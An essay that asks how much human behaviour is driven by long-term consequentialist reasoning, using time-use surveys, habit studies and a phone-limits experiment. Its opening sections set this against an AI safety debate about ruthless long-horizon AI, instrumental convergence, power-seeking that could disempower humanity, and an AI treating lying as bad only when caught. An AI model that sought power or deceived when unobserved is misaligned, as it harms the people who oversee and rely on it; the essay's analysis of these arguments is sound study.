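# How much of human behaviour is driven by long-term consequentialist reasoning

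## What counts as acting on long-term consequences

Long-term consequentialist reasoning means choosing an act because of what one expects it to bring about months or years later. Psychologists and economists study how far people do this in order to understand saving, health and self-control. The answer has lately become evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people expect powerful AI to be a ruthless long-horizon optimiser, an agent that picks whatever act best serves its goals over a long future, with nothing but those goals to restrain it. Others reply that people are intelligent and do not behave like that. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects ruthless AI, has an invented optimist make this reply in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) and grants the point about people ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). In *6 reasons why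 “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says his own side faces a real question about why human brains do not always produce ruthless behaviour, and he proposes that the answer is an innate reward for other people's approval.

The expectation of ruthlessness relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that most long-term goals give an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own continuation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as the claim's most prominent advocates. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no leading defence of the claim establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity.

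### The terms

To use people as evidence in this dispute, one needs terms that an observer could apply to a particular act on a particular day.

The definition of long-term consequentialist reasoning contains a "because". Someone who brushes her teeth tonight prevents decay years from now, but if she brushes because it is bedtime, decay plays no part in the choice. Byrnes describes consequentialism in a machine as having desires about what happens in the future and running some search for actions that fulfil them. The human version needs the same two ingredients, at least in rough form, and it needs distance as well. A cook who salts the water for pasta she will eat in ten minutes is reasoning from consequences, only near ones. The threshold of months is a convention, and a person saving for a car to buy in three months falls just inside it. (Philosophers also use "consequentialism" for the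 moral theory that judges acts by their results. Here the word describes how an agent chooses, whatever its morals.)

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an act, so that the situation prompts the act without deliberation. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), a habit forms when a person repeats a rewarded act in a stable setting until the setting alone brings the act to mind, even without the goal that first motivated it. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) treats habit as the source of an impulse that competes with other impulses, so the situation can fail to produce the act. Someone who habitually checks their phone but has resolved to cut down may or may not reach for it when it buzzes, depending on which impulse is stronger at that moment.

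Gardner and colleagues also distinguish habitual instigation, where habit selects which act to start, from habitual execution, where habit carries the act through. Execution is habitual when someone decides to take a shower and then soaps and rinses without attention, while instigation is habitual when someone steps into the shower automatically after waking up and then washes with care. They define both as habitual behaviour, so an act can be both habitual and intentional, and the number of habitual acts doesn't measure how much deliberate choice went into them.

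An action is goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, or when its power to produce that outcome changes. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) explains the two usual tests using an animal that presses a lever for food. Researchers make the food aversive, or stop delivering it after a press, and see whether the pressing changes. An animal whose pressing changes may have looked only a few seconds ahead, so goal-directed action is a much wider class than long-term consequentialist reasoning. Showing that an act is not a habit therefore doesn't show that it aims at anything months away.

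Immediate reward is pleasure, relief or pride that arrives with the act or moments later. It can also support a long-term plan. Byrnes argues that the person saving for the car feels proud today and probably tells friends about the plan, and that this present feeling outweighs the unpleasantness of saving. A routine is a sequence of acts that a person repeats at about the same times and places. The repetition may come from habit, fresh decisions or an employer's rota.

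### Horizon, consistency and restraint

The phrase "ruthless optimiser" combines three separate properties: how far ahead an agent looks, how consistently it pursues its goals, and whether anything else restrains it.

An agent with a short horizon has little reason to gather power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a critique of the argument that AI threatens human existence, gives the example of a player in a timed chess game who wants above all to win that game. The player would lose time by stopping to gather resources and use them to get better at chess.

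How consistently an agent pursues an outcome is a separate question. A utility maximiser, in Grace's usage, always does what scores highest on one fixed measure of value, given its beliefs. She contrasts it with "pseudo-agents", which push towards an outcome in many circumstances but don't take every effective opportunity to bring it about. All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents to differing degrees, because full maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform. She puts a thermostat at one end of the scale and, far along it, a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She guesses that people are not very far along, but are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

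Restraint concerns what an agent will refuse to do even when it would help. Byrnes holds that algorithms that search for whatever maximises an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Many ambitious people, however, would not lie even if they were sure of getting away with it. Whether to call their honesty a limit or another goal is partly a matter of labelling, but the two lead to different choices when one lie would prevent ten lies by other people. Someone whose goal is to reduce lying in the world would tell the lie, while someone who treats honesty as a limit on her own conduct would not.

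An agent can have some of these properties without the others. A chess program is consistent and unrestrained, but its horizon ends with the game, and Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AI to play chess. A father who saves for eighteen years towards his daughter's education, breaks his diet every weekend and would never steal has a long horizon, middling consistency and firm restraint. The claim that "people are not ruthless optimisers" is true if people lack even one of the three properties, so it doesn't establish whether they have the other two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of the optimist's reply that is mostly about consistency. He denies that AI models must fix on one narrow goal and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He also observes that models become more coherent over long tasks as they become more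 capable.

### Three ways for an aim to drive an act

Suppose a man took up running three mornings a week to avoid the heart disease that killed his father. Whether this long-term aim drives this morning's run depends on what "drives" means. On the *thought* reading, it does if he is thinking of his heart when he sets out. On the *dependence* reading, it does if he would stop once running no longer protected his heart. On the *origin* reading, it does if the run is part of a routine he adopted for that aim.

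Thought is the easiest of these to check, because one can interrupt people and ask. Practised behaviour also scores lowest on this test. *The Role of Habits in Self-Control* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers primed runners with their own stated motives for running. These goals brought running to mind for occasional runners. Runners with strong habits were no faster to identify words about running after the same prompt, because they had come to associate running with the settings where they ran. A thought can also accompany an act without causing it, since the man may think of his father on every run but run for the company.

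Dependence comes closest to what the two camps disagree about, since an optimiser drops an act that no longer serves its goal and switches when it finds a better one. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which keeps a house tidy but has no tendency to find new ways of doing so. Its designer chose every reflex to keep the house tidy, so that aim drives all of the machine's motions by origin. But the machine would move in the same way even if this stopped tidying anything, so the aim drives none of its motions by dependence.

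Dependence is also the hardest to establish, partly because of timing. Wood and colleagues open with a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it, and then goes round to another. His walking began to depend on whether it would get him inside only after a minute or two. Any judgement about dependence therefore has to state how long the person is given to adjust, and for long-term aims a fair delay might be weeks.

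An experimenter can also remove an aim that was not driving the behaviour. De Houwer gives the example of a regular cinema-goer who keeps eating popcorn after it has gone stale. This looks like habit, but the person may care more about the full cinema experience, which includes popcorn, than about the taste. Some psychologists go further and hold that goals drive all behaviour, so the professor must still have had the goal of using the old entrance. Wood and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this view, because its defenders can always propose another goal, however many have been ruled out. De Houwer accepts that if further studies do not support the goal-directed account, one should conclude that the act is habitual. People's stated aims do not settle whether an act is habitual either. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept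 taking it whether they framed their intention as cutting their carbon footprint or as getting to school.

If the man runs both for his heart and for his friends, and either reason would be enough on its own, he will keep running when the benefit to his heart disappears. A strict test of dependence therefore gives the long-term aim no weight, which seems too harsh.

On the broadest reading, behaviour counts if it originated in long-term reasoning, even if the person no longer thinks about the consequences. This would include many habits that Wood and colleagues call "goal aligned", which produce a desired result without a goal prompting them at the time, as when a driver reaches for the seatbelt without thinking of safety. Gardner and colleagues note that people often form such habits deliberately to stick to a plan despite temptation, and that some go to the gym even when they lack enthusiasm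 because being there triggers the exercise. A few minutes of planning can therefore shape years of behaviour. But this reading has no natural stopping point. If a woman moved to Leeds at twenty-five for her career, it would count her buying bread there at fifty as a result of her career plan, which few people would accept.

### Hours, acts, thoughts and decisions

A share also needs a denominator, and there are at least four candidates.

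Measuring behaviour in hours relies on a time diary, a record of everything a person did over a day and how long each activity lasted. Long activities dominate the total, and an entry such as "work, 9 to 5" doesn't show why the person worked. Counting acts instead gives more weight to whatever people do often and briefly. The count also depends on how finely acts are divided. A ten-minute shower could be one act, or three if turning on the water, soaking and lathering are counted separately.

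Data on thoughts come from experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people at intervals or at random moments to report what they are doing or thinking. This method picks up plans that people never act on, and it misses plans that they now carry out without thinking about them.

The remaining option is to weight decisions by their effects. Choosing a training course may take one evening and affect the next thirty years, so it should count for more than choosing a sandwich. But weighting a decision requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, and decisions with large effects are rare in ordinary days. If someone makes twenty life-shaping decisions in fifty years, each on a separate day, a randomly chosen day has about a 1 in 900 chance of including one.

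### A nurse's Tuesday

This example covers twelve hours of a hospital nurse's ordinary Tuesday, with invented but plausible figures. She trained as a nurse because she wanted a secure career. Her wages pay this month's rent. At the end of her shift she attends a session on dialysis. She would skip it if it did not lead towards a specialist post in two years, and she thinks about that post for ten minutes of the session. She has no distant aim while she eats lunch or watches television. An automatic contribution also goes into her pension that day.

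| Part of the day | Time | Thought: is she thinking of a long-term aim? | Dependence: would she stop if the aim lapsed? | Origin: did she adopt the routine for a long-term aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 1 h | No | No | Yes |
| Shift: ward work | 6 h | No | No, the rent is due | Yes |
| Shift: dialysis session | 1.5 h | For ten minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Lunch | 0.5 h | No | No | No |
| Evening television | 3 h | No | No | No |
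| Pension contribution | None | No | Yes, once she cancelled it | Yes, if she chose it |
| Share of the twelve hours | | About 1% | About 13% | About 71% |

Every column describes the same day. The middle figure is the least stable because it depends on facts about her that no diary would record. If she had enough savings to live on until retirement age and stayed in the job only to build up her pension, the commute and the whole shift would depend on a long-term aim. Her score for dependence would rise from 13% to 71% without any change in what she does.

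The figures also change with the unit of measurement. Counting acts would raise the origin score well above 71%, because most of her separate acts happen on the ward, where she washes her hands and fills in charts dozens of times, while an evening of television might count as one act or three. If she were prompted at six random times during the twelve hours, she would be thinking of the specialist post at one of them on about one such Tuesday in twelve. If she also spends twenty minutes of the commute imagining next summer's holiday, the share of her time spent thinking about the distant future triples, though nothing she does that day serves the holiday.

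An automatic pension contribution takes none of a worker's time, so counting hours gives it no weight. Judged by its effects, it may matter more than anything else that happened that day, since thirty years of contributions will largely determine how she lives at seventy. But she made no decision about it that day. If she signed the form herself nine years ago, the decision should be counted on the day she signed. If her employer enrolled her by default and she never looked at the papers, whoever designed the scheme did the long-term reasoning, and a count of her own choices should leave the contribution out.

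## Counting the hours people give to work, upkeep and entertainment

Hours are the easiest of these units to collect because many governments already ask people how they spent a whole day. The *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers people in the United States aged 15 and over. About 6,100 people took part in 2025.

### How a diary becomes data

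An interviewer telephones one randomly chosen member of a household and goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person says how long each activity lasted and usually where it happened and who else was there. The interviewer does not ask why the person did it. Half of the diaries describe a Saturday or Sunday, so statisticians weight these down to two-sevenths of the total.

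If someone was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one. If the person can't say, the interviewer records whichever they mentioned first. Coders then follow detailed rules to give each activity a single six-digit code. Making breakfast for a son counts as housework, watching television with him counts as leisure, and golf with clients counts as work. Training done as part of a job also counts as work, so coders would classify the nurse's dialysis session as work, like the rest of her shift.

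The 2025 data include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November because the federal government shutdown stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November. Statisticians used diaries from the rest of the quarter to represent the missing weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't measure the error this caused, but its data have historically varied little with the season.

### The average American day

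Americans slept for an average of 9.0 hours a day in 2025 and spent 5.2 hours on leisure and sports, including 2.6 hours watching television. Work averaged only 3.0 hours because the figure includes weekends, students and retired people; full-time workers averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked. Household activities such as cooking and cleaning took about 2 hours, and socialising took 35 minutes.

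Education averaged 0.44 hours a day, or 26 minutes, split almost evenly between classes and homework. But only 8.5% of people did anything educational on a typical day, and they spent an average of more than five hours on it. Most of them were young, according to the figures by age.

| Hours per day, 2025 | Everyone 15 and over | Ages 15–19 | Ages 35–44 | Ages 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 3.45 | 0.09 | About 0 |
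| Work, including commuting | 3.32 | 0.71 | 4.83 | 0.26 |
| Household activities | 1.99 | 0.71 | 1.98 | 2.73 |
| Care of household members | 0.49 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.66 | 3.89 | 7.39 |
| Television (part of leisure) | 2.61 | 1.48 | 1.76 | 4.43 |
| Socialising (part of leisure) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

*Gender differences in time use across age groups*, which compares ten industrialised countries, found the same pattern, with study time close to zero after the age of 29. A diary from a forty-year-old engineer will therefore contain almost no education, although the years she spent studying decided what she does at work all day. Later in life, extra free time goes mostly to television. People aged 65 to 74 have three more hours of leisure a day than those aged 35 to 44, and they watch 2.4 more hours of television. (These are different people in the same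 year, so some of the gap may reflect when they were born.)

### The global human day

*The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates the average day of all 8 billion people, including babies. It combines time-use surveys from 58 countries with labour statistics from 139. Together these cover over 140 countries, and the paper uses regional averages for the rest. For children too young for the surveys, it uses a model based on school enrolment, teaching hours, child employment and a handful of studies of how children spend their time.

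The study sorted activities by "motivating outcome", meaning the physical result an activity is meant to bring about. A restaurant cook and a parent cooking at home are both counted as preparing food, and a bus driver and her passengers are all counted as transporting humans. The label is a little misleading, since the driver may be motivated only by her wages.

The study counts an activity as entertainment only if it doesn't contribute to something else, so reading for school counts as schooling. Even so, entertainment, which the study labels passive, interactive and social activity, takes up the most waking time, at 4.6 hours a day or about 31%. It includes screens, books, games, company and doing nothing. Economic activity takes 2.6 hours a day, equivalent to a 41-hour week for everyone in the labour force. Schooling and research take 1.07 hours, or about 7% of waking time. That is more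 than twice the American share for education, mainly because the global average includes children.

How people divide their time also varies with wealth. In low-income countries people spend more than an hour a day growing and collecting food, while in high-income countries they spend less than five minutes. People in high-income countries spend about an hour and a half more each day on entertainment, meals and active recreation, which is roughly the time they save on growing and collecting food.

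### How many hours could serve a distant aim?

Americans are awake for an average of 14.97 hours a day. The share of that time that could serve an aim more than a year away depends on how a few activities are classified, so the table gives a strict and a generous estimate.

| Activity | Hours per day | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| Work, job search and commuting | 3.32 | No, it pays this month's rent | Yes, it builds a career |
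| Care of children in the household | 0.36 | No, the child needs a bath now | Yes, it invests in the future adult |
| Sport and exercise | 0.34 | No, it is fun | Yes, it protects later health |
| Volunteering, civic and religious activity | 0.28 | No, it is company and custom | Yes, it serves a distant cause or an afterlife |
| Household management | 0.17 | No, it is this week's paperwork | Yes, it includes financial planning |
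| Total hours | | 0.44 | 4.91 |
| Share of waking hours | | 3% | 33% |

The true share could fall outside the range between these two figures. Some students work only because they have a test on Friday, and some are in school because the law requires it, so the share could be below 3%. One could also argue that socialising maintains lifelong friendships and that reading improves the mind, and including both would raise the generous count to 38%. Similar choices give about 7% and 30% for the global figures.

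Paid work accounts for 22 percentage points of the 30-point gap. Neither counting all of it nor counting none of it is believable for everyone, since some people would leave their job if the wages stopped, and others accept poor wages now for the sake of a job they hope to get later. If a fifth of all working time were like the nurse's dialysis session, which took up a fifth of her shift, the strict count would rise from 3% to about 7%.

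Some of the hours outside the generous count are consistent with long-term planning, because even someone who optimised only for the long term would have to eat, wash, shop and clean. This upkeep takes about 4.5 hours a day, or 30% of waking time. Leisure other than sport takes another 32%, and odds and ends such as phone calls make up the rest of the hours outside the count. So the dispute about whether people resemble long-term optimisers depends mainly on why they work and why they spend nearly five hours a day on entertainment and rest.

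### What a diary hides

A diary can't settle either question, because it doesn't record motives. Thoughts are even harder to identify. The survey has a category for relaxing and thinking, which averages 21 minutes a day, but respondents don't report what they thought about. The "sleeping" category includes sleeplessness, so it counts the time a woman lies awake at 3 a.m. working out whether she can afford to retire.

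Recording only one main activity at a time also leaves out a lot of behaviour. Childcare is an exception, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts the time people spend looking after children while mainly doing something else. For adults living with a child under 13, this came to 5.1 hours a day, including 1.9 hours of leisure, none of which is in the table above. Adults with a child under six spent 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity, and those whose youngest child was between 6 and 17 spent 47 minutes. If raising children is a long-term project, the averages leave out most of the time people spend on it.

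The survey probably undercounts phone use in the same way, because someone who checks Instagram a dozen times during dinner and a film is unlikely to report it as her main activity. In the survey, games and leisure computer use, including social media, take up 37 minutes a day. In a 2020 experiment, software on people's phones recorded about two and a half hours a day on just six kinds of app. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the experiment's participants were recruited through social media and its figure includes web browsing and YouTube.

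### Is the entertainment what people want?

Someone who optimises for the long term might watch television every evening if enjoyment were one of her goals. Entertainment is better evidence against the view that people optimise this way if they would choose less of it when deciding in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this for phones in the experiment just mentioned.

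"Digital Addiction", a 2022 paper by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person could not immediately override it. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% of this group set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the experiment ended. The group's average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits.

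A second random draw decided who would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 12 minutes a day lower between three and six weeks after they ended. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as a sign of habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

The participants had three weeks' notice of this bonus. Someone who planned ahead would have started cutting down at once, because that would have made the later reduction easier. People predicted the lasting effect of the bonus quite accurately, so they understood how the habit worked, but they mostly didn't act on this before the payments began. Their early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of the habit.

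The researchers' best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as using more today than one would have chosen in advance, which later sections discuss as present bias. They estimated the 48 minutes from the 22 minutes that people saved by setting limits, assuming that the limits removed the whole problem. They then added the long-run effect of weaker habits, since less use today reduces use tomorrow. More than half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate, so the measured 16% reduction is more reliable.

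Even that number may not apply to other people or other years. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys helped people choose limits that matched their own ideal use. Allcott and colleagues suspect that offering the limits without that guidance would have had a smaller effect. But when they reweighted the sample to better match the American population, the estimated share due to self-control problems rose. An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong also compared people's ideal use with their actual use, and its results were consistent with significant self-control problems.

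People also vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% wanted no change in how long they used their phones. The researchers estimate that people would still choose more than two-thirds of their time on these apps if they decided beforehand.

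People might still not approve of all of that time on full reflection. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does and would prefer a world without it. A time limit can't reveal such a preference, since it changes only one person's use. The limits also applied over a very short horizon. Someone who restricts tomorrow's Instagram use may want to concentrate better that afternoon, and may have no aim that lies years away. The experiment best shows an inconsistency between what people plan and what they do.

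The 31% also should not be applied to all entertainment, because the experiment did not test television. Television takes about four times as many hours in the national diaries as games and leisure computer use. When the researchers asked participants which activities they did too much or too little, the five that drew the most complaints were social media, smartphones, exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement, not television. So at least some people think they are neglecting some of their long-term aims.

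Some researchers object to the word "addiction". Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults about Instagram and concluded that most excessive use comes from habit, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. By addiction they mean a cluster of symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. Allcott and colleagues use the word for habit formation combined with poor self-control, so the two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Anderson and Wood also suspect that news coverage leads people to overestimate how addicted they are. If so, survey complaints about overuse are weak evidence, and the minutes that the app recorded deserve more weight. News coverage may also affect those minutes, because people who have read that they are addicted may set themselves tighter limits.

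## Counting how many daily acts are habits

Anderson and Wood's conclusion covers only Instagram, but other psychologists have tried to measure how much of the whole day people spend acting out of habit. Their estimates range from 35% to 88%. *Life on autopilot* (2025), a news report on the most recent study, rounds the highest up to 90% in its headline. The estimates differ so much mainly because the researchers meant different things by "habit".

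### Acts repeated in the same place

For *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wood, Quinn and Kashy gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour. At each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about. They also reported how often they had done the same thing in the past month and whether they usually did it in the same place. The researchers counted an act as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location. They didn't tell the students that the study was about habits until it was over.

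In Study 1, 70 students kept the diary for a day and recorded one act per chime. Habits made up 35% of those acts. In Study 2, 209 students kept it for two days and could list everything they were doing at each chime, and the figure rose to 43%. The researchers had expected this increase, because people who can name only one act tend to name the one that needs their attention. A student who was drinking coffee while writing an essay would probably have reported the essay.

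The share of habits in Study 2 varied widely between activities.

| Type of act | Share of diary entries | Share of these acts that were habits |
|---|---|---|
| School work | 32% | 32% |
| Entertainment, news and information | 14% | 54% |
| Social interaction | 10% | 47% |
| Eating and drinking | 7% | 46% |
| Washing and dressing | 4% | 88% |
| Travel | 4% | 58% |
| Going to sleep and waking up | 3% | 81% |
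| Exercise | 1% | 44% |
| Paid work | 1% | 55% |
| Cleaning | 1% | 21% |
| Relaxing | 1% | 48% |
| Other | 21% | 32% |

School work has the clearest link to a distant aim, and it was one of the least habitual activities. Part of the reason may be that an act had to be done in a consistent place to count as a habit. A student who reads every day, but sometimes in the library, sometimes on the bus and sometimes in bed, has no reading habit by this measure.

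Two raters then judged whether each student's thoughts were about the act in progress. In Study 1, thoughts matched the act 40% of the time during habits and 70% during other acts. In Study 2, the figures were 44% and 60%. Habits might be easier activities, so the researchers repeated the comparison for only watching television and driving, which students did habitually about half the time. Thoughts matched the act in 28% of the habitual cases and 49% of the others.

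The raters defined a match broadly. If someone was eating, a thought about how good the bread was counted as a match, and so did the thought that she needed to eat better to get back into shape. Only the second thought is about a result months away, and the published figures don't separate the two. So a 60% match doesn't mean that 60% of acts came with a thought about a goal, let alone a distant one. Thoughts that didn't match could also be about the future, as when one student thought about where to go for spring break while exercising.

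The students in Study 2 also rated how important each act was for achieving their personal goals, from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (highly important). The average was 2.47, below the midpoint of 3. Habits scored 0.72 points lower than other acts, which implies averages of roughly 2.1 and 2.8. Most of what the students did therefore seemed to them only mildly useful for their goals, whether near or distant.

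But rating acts one at a time undervalues those whose benefits build up. Skipping toothbrushing for one night does almost no harm, so a student could honestly give toothbrushing a 1, even though she would lose teeth if she skipped it for years. Washing and dressing, which includes toothbrushing, was also the most habitual category.

Students have unusual days, and Wood and colleagues suspected that other people might have more habits. In *Habits Across the Lifespan*, Quinn and Wood used the same hourly diary with 100 people aged 17 to 79, recruited through a fitness club. They classified 47% of acts as habits, and the average importance rating was almost the same, at 2.51. Age made no difference to the share of habits, though only 5% of the participants were 60 or older. Habits made up 52% of acts among people who worked outside the home and 34% among those who did not, although the second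 group contained only 21 people.

Quinn and Wood suggest that habits help people get through their responsibilities efficiently. Another explanation is that a job sends people to the same place every day, so more of what they do fits the definition of a habit. A surgeon who operates every weekday in the same theatre would count as acting out of habit, however hard she was concentrating. The definition can also miss habits. *The Situated Assessment Method* proposes counting how regularly people do something when they have the chance, and gives the example of a person who goes to mass every Christmas Eve. This is as regular as switching off the light on leaving a room, but the definition excludes it because it doesn't happen "just about every day".

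### Acts that feel automatic

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sent 105 adults in Australia and the United Kingdom six text messages a day for a week. Each message asked what the person was doing, whether they had started it automatically, whether they were carrying it out automatically and whether they had intended to do it. The older diaries could not distinguish acts started by habit from acts carried out by habit, because an act repeated in the same place might be either. Participants started 65% of their acts by habit and carried out 88% at least partly by habit, while 76% were in line with their intentions.

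Of these three figures, the 88% has the least to do with how people choose. It covers any act that was "at least partly on autopilot", as *BBC Science Focus* puts it in an interview with Benjamin Gardner, one of the researchers. The news site Silicon Canals, in a detailed account of the paper, gives the example of a jogger on an unfamiliar route. She watches for every turning but moves her legs without thinking about it, so the run counts as habitually executed, whatever her reason for going.

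The 65% is more relevant because it concerns which act a person started. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to use the same 3,755 replies and gives the exact wording of the questions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that deciding to act was something they did "automatically" and "without thinking". The average rating was 4.34, just above the midpoint of 4. Rebar and colleagues classed each act as either habitual or not, so an act that barely passed their cut-off counts as much towards the 65% as one rated 7.

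More than two-thirds of the variation in the ratings came from the same person giving different answers at different moments. *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) reports that only two of the 105 participants said they always acted intentionally and never out of habit.

The results are closer to shares of time, although the researchers describe them as shares of behaviours. The messages came at random moments within two-hour windows that the participants had chosen, so they were far more likely to arrive during a two-hour film than during the few seconds it takes to lock a door. The researchers suspect that they missed many such brief habits. Counting every separate act would therefore probably have produced a figure above 65%.

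### Habitual and intended at once

*Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), the University of Surrey's press release on these results, reports that 46% of acts were both instigated by habit and intended, although its headline treats autopilot and choice as opposites. This figure and the totals of 65% and 76% are enough to fill in a two-by-two table of habit and intention.

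| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit instigated the act | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Habit did not instigate the act | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Habit started an act that the person had not intended only about a fifth of the time, so "two-thirds on autopilot" does not mean that two-thirds of acts were unplanned. Gardner told BBC Science Focus that arriving at work automatically triggers him to make a cup of tea. If he also intends to have one, that act would count among the 46% that were both started by habit and intended.

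The paper's breakdown, as Silicon Canals reports it, has the same 46% and 30% but puts habit without intention at 17%, not 19%. The difference is too small to affect the argument. Rounding could explain part of it, and the rest may come from a narrower definition. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) describes this group as the one-sixth of acts that people both started and carried out by habit and that served no goal. That definition would exclude unintended acts that started by habit but then needed attention.

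The table gives little support for the University of Surrey's suggestion that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt those that don't. The university bases this on the 46% of acts that were both started by habit and intended. If habit and intention were unrelated, the figure would be about 49%, because 65% of acts were started by habit and 76% were intended. People intended 71% of the acts that habit started and 86% of the others. People may well build habits out of things they meant to do, but showing this would require following the habits over time.

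The 46% of acts that were both habitual and intended raise the same problem as the man who ran both for his heart and for his friends, since habit or intention might have been enough on its own. Intention could therefore account for from 30% to 76% of acts, depending on how many of the 46% are attributed to it. The researchers see the same problem with bad habits, according to Silicon Canals. Hiding the cigarettes will probably work only for smokers who already want to stop, because the others will go and find them.

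### Intended for when?

Even the 76% does not measure long-term consequentialist reasoning. For the intention question, participants reported whether they had "a plan or a goal" to do what they were doing, and a plan to eat lunch at one o'clock is enough for a yes.

What people were doing sets a rough limit on how many of their intended acts could have served long-term aims. According to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals*, employment, education and volunteering made up 21.7% of the replies, housework and childcare 17.9%, and exercise 5.9%. Even if people intended all of these acts and did them for the sake of something years away, they would account for only 45.5% of the replies. At least 30 of the 76 percentage points for intended acts must therefore have come from other activities, such as watching screens, eating, travelling and relaxing. Some of those may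 also serve a distant aim, but the fact that people said they intended them doesn't show that they do.

Habitual acts can still be connected with the distant future. The 65% includes any acts that participants once chose for a long-term reason and now perform without thinking. A later section discusses the plans behind such routines. Relying on habit also isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. Rebar cites a 2017 paper in which people who were paid to perform well tended to abandon their habits and deliberate, and did worse than those who acted habitually.

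### Can people tell when they are acting out of habit?

All these figures are based on self-reports. The 2002 diaries asked how often and where people did something, which is fairly simple to report. It is harder to report having started an act without noticing, as the 2025 study asked people to do. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* (2025) points out that a message that interrupts an automatic act can also make the person reflect on it. By then the act is no longer automatic.

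In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) tested whether people underestimate how much habit influences their behaviour. They asked American college students why they drank coffee, and the students said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit, according to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week. The students did drink more coffee when they were tired, but habit had an equally strong influence.

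In an online experiment with 809 adults, people who turned down a stranger's request for help similarly blamed their mood and overlooked habit. Across the two studies, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as these inner states did.

If participants in the 2025 study made the same mistake, the true share of habitual acts is above 65% and the share of intended acts may be below 76%. The comparison isn't exact, though. Students who said they drank coffee because they were tired were overrating the effect of a feeling, which isn't evidence that people invent long-term aims to explain their habits. They were also explaining their behaviour in general, while Rebar and colleagues asked about one act that was under way or had just ended.

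The students in the 2002 study seem to have known that they lacked an explanation for their habits. When they rated possible causes of each act, they rated other people and the situation as weaker influences on habits than on other acts. They also rated reasons within themselves, such as liking the activity, slightly lower for habits.

Other errors make the 65% too high. The rating scale measures whether an act felt automatic, but some automatic acts, such as looking up when a door slams, aren't habits because people never learned them by repetition. The participants were also volunteers, and 71% of them were women. Volunteers tend to be more conscientious than average, and conscientious people form habits more readily. Because the errors run in both directions, it's hard to say whether 65% is too high or too low overall. The figure also doesn't contradict the earlier 35% to 47%, since the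 studies measured different things in different people.

### Predicting behaviour from its setting

In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues used more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing by hospital staff, instead of self-reports. For each person, they used machine learning to find which features of the situation, such as the day of the week or the time since the last gym visit, best predicted whether that person would act. The better these features predicted the behaviour, the stronger the researchers took the habit to be.

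Gym habits typically took months to form, while handwashing habits took weeks. One plausible reason is that people wash their hands more often than they go to the gym. A nurse may wash her hands dozens of times in a shift, and so more often in a fortnight than a gymgoer exercises in a year. Rebar puts the usual time to form a habit at around two months for something people do once a day, but cites a 2021 study in which it ranged from 4 to 335 days. Burgler (2026) found that some habits grew stronger over time while others faded, and that the difference was related to how often people repeated the act, how complex it was and how stable the setting was.

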